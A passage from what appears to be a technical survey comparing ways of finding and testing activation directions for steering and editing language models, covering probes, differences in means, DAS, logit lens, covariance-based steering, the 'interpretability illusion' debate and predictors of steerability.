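Bhalla and colleagues think that the probes and differences in means learned spurious correlations in the training sentences. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because many directions can separate 200 pairs of sentences perfectly, and we can't tell from accuracy which of them the model uses. The noise cancelling described earlier can't be the whole problem, since the difference in means also did poorly and pointed in a similar direction to the probe.

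The task may have favoured the lens, because the lens raises the score of a word the model could write next, while a probe for yoga is trained to detect text that already mentions yoga. The researchers suggest that a similar contrast, between past and future tokens, explains why the two kinds of direction were nearly perpendicular. In the last layer, the row of U for "yoga" is also the gradient of that word's score, if we ignore the final normalisation. The success of the lens is therefore some evidence for directions based on the output, at least when success is judged by a single word.

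The lens is harder to use for broader concepts. For religion and gendered language, the experimenters had to choose ten relevant tokens by hand, and they could not use the lens to make a model write in French. No method worked consistently across these three concepts and the two models tested on them, though prompting generally worked best.

### The nearest test of CCA-like steering

One of the baselines in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* is spectral editing, the intervention closest to SVCCA in these comparisons. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

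| Method | AxBench | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Spectral editing | 0.24 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 0.53 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Spectral editing hardly changed any of the scores. In a separate test with 20-turn conversations, at least 98% of the replies were fluent but at most 2% expressed the concept, so the edit was too weak rather than too disruptive. This may be because spectral editing works by projection, which can keep or remove what an activation already contains but cannot add much of a concept that is absent from the prompt. Adding a multiple of the same directions might work better, so the result doesn't rule out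 steering with CCA.

Partial least squares is closely related to CCA, but maximises covariance instead of correlation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses it to steer six models towards or away from correct answers, with random and perpendicular directions as controls. But with a binary label, the first direction from partial least squares is the difference in means, so this experiment is unlikely to be a separate test of CCA's approach.

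Sadeghi and Becker provide indirect evidence on whether directions shared between models are good for steering. Probes transferred from one model to another kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the transferred difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect. Nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. Still, the tendency suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed, and SVCCA measures only the similarity in reading.

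### Removing a planted topic

Contrastive covariance steering starts from δ, the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all the concepts. For each concept c, let S_c be the average of xxᵀ, where x is an activation minus that overall average. The method computes

A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. It takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, which are directions along which the target varies more than the others do, and projects δ onto them. Unlike discriminant analysis, this cannot inflate low-variance directions, because a projection can only keep a component of δ or remove it.

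To test whether the projection removes irrelevant material, the researchers built two training sets of equal size for each of ten AxBench concepts. One had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The skewed data lowered the unprojected direction's score from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected direction still scored 0.543. Cosine similarity with the direction for the overrepresented topics was 0.07 with the projection and 0.85 without it. Removing that topic direction itself, which requires knowing what it is, gave a score of 0.583.

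This is good evidence that unwanted differences between examples can spoil a difference in means, and that covariances from other concepts can help remove them. The projection also improved ordinary differences in means by 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench in all three models.

The headline scores call for some caution, partly because the researchers tuned the method's two settings, k and r, for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, its AxBench score for Gemma fell from 0.84 to 0.70, still higher than the score of any other steering method in the study. The researchers also chose each dose by its score on the evaluation prompts, as they did for the other methods. Human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the automated judge, but most responses had only one rater. Four of the five authors list the company Tavus as an affiliation, and the researchers plan to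 release their code only after acceptance.

The study includes no trained probe and no direction trained on outputs, so we can only compare contrastive covariance steering with ReFT-r1 across papers. In Gemma-2-9B, contrastive covariance steering scored 1.75 times as high as the difference in means. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 1.96 times as high as the difference in means at layer 20 of the same model. The two papers used different judges, prompts and numbers of concepts, so the gap between these ratios is too small to favour either method.

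### The methods side by side

The table summarises the evidence for each kind of direction. The entries come from different models and tasks, so it isn't a ranking.

| Source of the direction | What it is fitted to | Best evidence of an effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | Correlation with another network's activations | Keeping 25 of 512 directions nearly preserved image-classification accuracy (Raghu and colleagues) | Ignores the output; no known steering test |
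| Spectral editing | Covariance with demonstrations of a behaviour | Small gains in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Too weak to introduce new concepts |
| Linear probe | Labels | Second to DAS in CausalGym with a tuned penalty (Arora and colleagues) | Can detect a concept well but steer badly |
| Difference in means | Average activations for each label | Steered over twice as well as the probe in AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Includes anything else that differs between the examples |
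| Contrastive covariance steering | Labels and variation in other concepts | Lost 12% with a planted topic, against 46% without projection | Untested against trained probes or directions trained on outputs |
| Output gradient | The effect of a very small step | Nearly matched RLACE on gender in GPT-2 (Fabien) | Did poorly in GPT-J; ignores how activations normally vary |
| Logit lens | Nothing; uses the model's output weights | About 50% success on single-word topics (Bhalla and colleagues) | Hard to apply to concepts that single words don't capture |
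| DAS | Answers after interchanges | Highest scores in CausalGym | Can exceed the network's own effect |
| ReFT-r1 | Example responses and detection | Best steering direction in AxBench | Well behind prompting in the larger model |

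## How should one judge which direction is most salient?

The rankings in the previous section depended on which score we used. A direction is salient only relative to some measure, so we have to choose the measure first.

### Seven measures

| Measure | What we learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Whether another network has the same pattern | All later layers, and the size of the activations |
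| Probe accuracy | Whether we can read the property | Whether later layers read it too |
| Variance | How much activations normally differ along the direction | What the differences are about, and whether they matter |
| Gradient size | How steeply the output changes for a tiny push | How far activations normally move, and any curve in the output |
| Effect per unit step | How far the output moves for a push of fixed length | Whether that length is normal for the direction |
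| Effect per standard deviation | How far the output moves for a typical change along the direction | Which property is behind the change |
| Loss of behaviour on removal | Whether the behaviour survives without the direction | Backup copies, and damage from unusual activations |

Canonical correlation, probe accuracy and variance come from the activations alone, so we can't infer causal effects from them. For a linear output, the gradient size equals the effect per unit step. The two differ when the output is nonlinear, for example because of saturation.

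The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone building a monitor to flag a property needs probe accuracy and may not care whether the network uses the direction. But changing the output, or learning how the network computes it, requires intervening on the direction.

### Steps of one standard deviation

A unit step can be tiny for one direction and enormous for another. In the birth-year experiment on Llama, a unit step was about seven standard deviations along the least-squares direction but only a third of one along the DAS direction. Measuring steps in standard deviations makes them comparable. For a linear output with gradient g, a step of one standard deviation along v changes the output by

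(g·v) √(vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a single neuron, this number stays the same if its activation grows tenfold and its outgoing weight shrinks tenfold.

In the two-neuron network, h₁ = z + n carries the property z, h₂ = n + e carries only noise, and the output is h₁ + h₂. The last two columns of the table describe interchanges from inputs with z = 1 into inputs with z = −1.

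| Direction | Standard deviation of the reading | Effect per unit step | Effect per standard deviation | Average effect of an interchange | Interchanges that lower the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| Difference in means | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 8% |
| Output gradient | 1.62 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 25% |

The gradient has the largest effect per standard deviation, but most of that effect has little to do with the property. The step raises both neurons by 1.15, the same change as raising n by 1.15 while keeping z fixed. Across inputs, n accounts for 76% of the variance in the output and z for 19%, so the direction that moves the output most is mainly a direction for n.

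The output rises by 2 when z goes from −1 to 1, so the property's own effect is 2. Adding the full difference in means, (2, 0), reproduces this change exactly for every input. An interchange along the gradient also raises the output by 2 on average, but it copies the noise n as well. In a quarter of pairs, the difference in noise outweighs the property's effect and the output falls.

Projecting out the difference in means removes the property's whole contribution to the output, and so does projecting out the gradient, so this effect doesn't distinguish the two directions either. But projecting out the gradient makes the output 0 for every input, whereas projecting out the difference in means leaves it varying with h₂.

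If the aim is to understand a feature, the best direction is therefore the one whose effect is closest to the feature's own effect and most consistent across inputs, which may not be the one with the largest effect. We know the feature's own effect here only because we built the network. In a real model, we can estimate it by changing the input, such as from "author" to "authors", and recording how the output changes.

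### A test procedure

To compare candidate directions in a real model, we can run these checks in order:

1. **Use held-out data.** Find the directions on one set of inputs and test them on another, preferably with different wording. Makelov and colleagues tested their trained directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They found that DAS could overfit badly when the training sentences used only a few names.
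2. **Take equal steps within the natural range.** Give every direction the same step in standard deviations, and keep the resulting readings within the range that real inputs produce. Report the length of each step too, since a long step can do more collateral damage.
3. **Compare with random directions.** Push along many random directions with the same step. Some of them should hold as much variance as the candidate. The difference between two randomly chosen activations is a convenient choice, since it tends to lie along high-variance directions. If a candidate is no better than a random direction, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 of them.
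4. **Vary the dose.** Push in both directions at several strengths. The effect should reverse with the sign of the push and grow steadily at first. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), several studies found that one fixed strength can steer some inputs too little and others too much, so we should look at individual inputs as well as the average.
5. **Remove the direction as well as adding it.** A push can work through a path that the network does not normally use. If removal weakens the behaviour by more than removing comparable random directions does, the network probably relies on something along the direction.
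6. **Check specificity.** Measure properties that should stay the same, especially those that tend to occur together with the target.
7. **Check that the output is still coherent.** Read samples and test unrelated tasks. A model that produces nonsense may appear to have stopped flattering or refusing.

We can then rank the directions by their intended effect at the largest dose that passes the checks on specificity and coherence. This may be enough for steering, but to make a claim about how the network works, we also need to know whether the intervention itself created the effect.

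### Can a direction work if the network never uses it?

The mix of h₁ and h₂ in the three-neuron network passed every test in the first section, although neither neuron affects the output in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in the middle layers pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the answer.

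The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also used it to find one in the hidden layer of an MLP (a block of neurons within one layer) that seemed to play almost no part in the task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting its output. The researchers also used the gradient of the later heads' preference between the two names as a direction in the residual stream.

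They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, measured in log-odds. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they interchanged | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
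| MLP, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Residual stream, gradient direction without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

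Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing it along a single direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In the residual stream, the DAS direction kept 91% of its effect after the same deletion of its disconnected part, and the gradient direction kept 95%, compared with 29% for the MLP direction. The two residual-stream directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.78, although the researchers found them by different methods. However, no part of the residual stream is truly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if none of three important heads read from it.

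The gradient did much better here than in most of the earlier comparisons. The researchers took the gradient of the heads' attention scores, which depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so the slope at one point predicts the effect of larger steps well. To do this, they had to know which heads mattered.

### The dispute over the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

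They first object that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would treat as a failure to find any structure. A large percentage change in log-odds can also be trivial when the initial preference is weak. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, half of the preference would be gone, but the answer would be the same. In this experiment, the model started with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that preference would leave odds of about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if it rarely flips the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three effects of this size together would flip it.

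Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the test can reject a sound direction. In the three-neuron network, the outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1). In the first section we deleted only h₁, which has no outgoing weight, but the full test deletes everything perpendicular to (0, 2, 1), including combinations of h₂ and h₃ whose effects cancel. For h₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that an interchange along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion.

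The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading mix of h₁ and h₂, which makes the mix look better than h₃. But both figures depend on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, h₃ and the mix both keep 100% of the effect, because the effect of an interchange grows with the square of the vector's length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger instead. The test can't separate h₃ from the mix here because the network has a single output, so only one direction has any effect, and both remainders point along it. An MLP that outputs 768 numbers has far more such directions, and there the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the two in the residual stream.

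Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts recalled by a larger GPT-2 model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only copy the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on new facts. This is a good reason to distrust those directions as explanations, and the first check in the procedure should catch the problem.

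The groups largely agree about the facts on the sentences with two names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, a trained direction flipped about 70% of answers from the residual stream and 4% from the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works partly through variation the network normally ignores. Wu and colleagues consider such directions normal in distributed representations, since activations naturally vary in directions with no outgoing weight. The distinction matters little for steering, but for locating a feature it also helps to interchange the whole activation. If one direction has a large effect where the whole activation has none, the network probably wasn't using that direction in the way the interchange suggests.

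### Leaving the normal range

Keeping an activation's value along one direction within its normal range does not guarantee that the whole activation is normal. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first neuron's value from the activation (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each value occurs in a normal activation.

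*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that three common methods produced activations that were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other. The methods were adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS.

Some departures are harmless, for example when the unusual part of the activation has no outgoing weight. Others can activate a path that is inactive on every real input. The paper illustrates this with a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. Four neurons feed three hidden units, and each unit is 0 unless its input is positive. The network outputs A if the units sum to more than 0. There are two inputs of each class, and the difference in means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

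| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ after steering = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ after steering = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B answers to A. It does this for B₁ through unit 3, which is inactive for all four real inputs, and for B₂ through unit 1, which A₁ also uses. Moving either steered activation to the nearest mix of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), reduces the total to 0, and the answer is no longer A. The paper takes this as a sign that steering worked only because it moved the activations outside their normal range. That standard may be too strict, since no real input produces the mix either, and the network does not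 classify it as A.

An unusual activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the network answers C if a signal from the context is strong enough. For B₁, the signal normally has to exceed 1.25, but after steering only 0.75. An experimenter who tested steering only with signals below 0.75 would miss this change. We should therefore repeat the specificity tests in varied contexts, including some where the target property is irrelevant.

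To reduce the problem, the researchers added a penalty to DAS training that keeps each altered activation close to the average of real activations with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without lowering the success rate of interchanges. In artificial tasks, directions that caused larger departures tended to transfer less well to new classes. But the researchers have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they recommend reporting any that are not known to be harmless.

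### Did the edit change what it was meant to change?

When removing a direction has no effect on behaviour, the network may not use the property, or the edit may have failed to remove it. Canby and colleagues tell these apart with their separately trained probes, which give two scores:

- Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction is to the intended one. After an edit from singular to plural, the probe should give "plural" a probability of 1. After a removal, it should give both values 0.5.
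- Selectivity measures how little the predictions for other properties change.

They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low reliability.

The experiments used BERT and sentences in which the verb had to agree with its subject. The aim was to change the grammatical number of the subject without changing that of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table shows four methods in the last layer, each at its best setting.

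| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Push across the classifiers' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Remove the classifiers' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove a subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from how they use the directions. Gradient edits like FGSM were the most reliable in the first nine of the twelve layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three, so the best way to edit a property evidently depends on the layer. More reliable edits tended to disturb BERT's choice of verb more.

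The removal methods' low completeness scores may not mean that information about number remains. English subjects are singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation with the number missing, and the probes weren't trained on any. Canby and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor scores. A probe could give "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every edited activation. All information about number would be gone, but the completeness score would be only 0.2, because the ideal probability is 0.5. Training a fresh probe on the edited activations, as INLP does after each round, would show whether the information is still there.

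Even so, the comparison is a reason to try exchanging a property's value as well as deleting it. An exchange is at least meant to produce an activation that a real sentence could produce.

### Detecting, steering and removing

A direction can work for detecting and steering a behavior but not for removing it. One 2026 forum post studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Llama 3. It compared the difference in means with the weights of a logistic-regression probe. Both directions detected sycophancy well, and steering against either one reduced it. Projecting out the difference in means also reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the probe's direction had no detectable effect.

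The two-neuron network showed the same pattern, but it doesn't always hold. For refusals in Gemma 2, the same post reports that removing the probe's direction worked, while removing the difference in means slightly increased refusals. The author attributes this to some other way in which the refusal examples differed, such as formality, which made up much of the difference in means.

A backup mechanism can hide the effect of removing a direction, so the post goes too far in treating removal as the only proof that a direction controls a behaviour. A direction that passes only the pushing test can still be used to control the behaviour.

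### Can we predict which directions will steer?

These tests take time, so researchers have looked for statistics that predict their results. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such statistics on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, using six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They steered with differences in means and defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer against steering strength.

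The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖d‖² / (total variance with the property + total variance without it)

where d is the difference in means and each total adds up the variances of all the neurons. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. It was still 0.74 after the researchers adjusted for differences between datasets, and the same after they adjusted for differences between layers. The average cosine between d and the differences for individual pairs of examples predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. The number of dimensions that the differences occupy was a weak predictor (0.16 to 0.39).

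In artificial activations with a known feature direction and many interfering features, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between d and the true direction. The ratio probably works because the difference in means is less contaminated by other features when the two classes are far apart relative to their spread.

Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that these are correlations, and that something else could cause both good separation and good steering. The ratio also doesn't depend on the later layers. In the two-neuron network it is 0.89, and it would still be 0.89 if we set both outgoing weights to zero, which would make steering impossible. Their study used multiple-choice answers and did not test whether the models stayed fluent.

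Step size may account for part of the correlation. If the dose is a multiple of d, a dataset with a longer d gets a larger step at the same nominal dose, and it also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) has this problem, because it added multiples of the unscaled difference in means to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the differences for individual pairs agreed less, so they partly cancelled and left a shorter average vector. A test with steps of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains.

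Braun also found that steering was stronger and more reliable when separation along the difference in means was better. Steering still moved about a third of all test examples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Separation along the LDA direction was less informative, because even a dataset that was hard to steer looked perfectly separable. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, LDA can separate almost any labels on the examples used to fit it.

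A predictor that takes the model's output into account should have an advantage. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept can be decoded using the model's output weights. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama, continents scored up to 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe decoded five kinds of fact with a score above 0.7, but decoding them with the output weights failed completely, and steering had no effect.

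Across concepts, the score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with steering efficiency in three models. Scores from a small Qwen model also predicted steering effects in the larger Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so researchers could screen concepts with less compute. But steering can still work when the score is low, as Nadaf found with function vectors.

The layer matters as well. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found that the best layers for steering differ a lot between concepts, so a direction tested at one fixed layer can look useless even though it would work at another. Strong steering was more likely at layers where the differences between paired examples, measured at the end of the prompt, point the same way. Researchers can check this agreement before they steer.

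There may also be no single best direction. Braun trained vectors for the same behaviours using seven kinds of prompt, including some with instructions or worked examples. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever kind was used.
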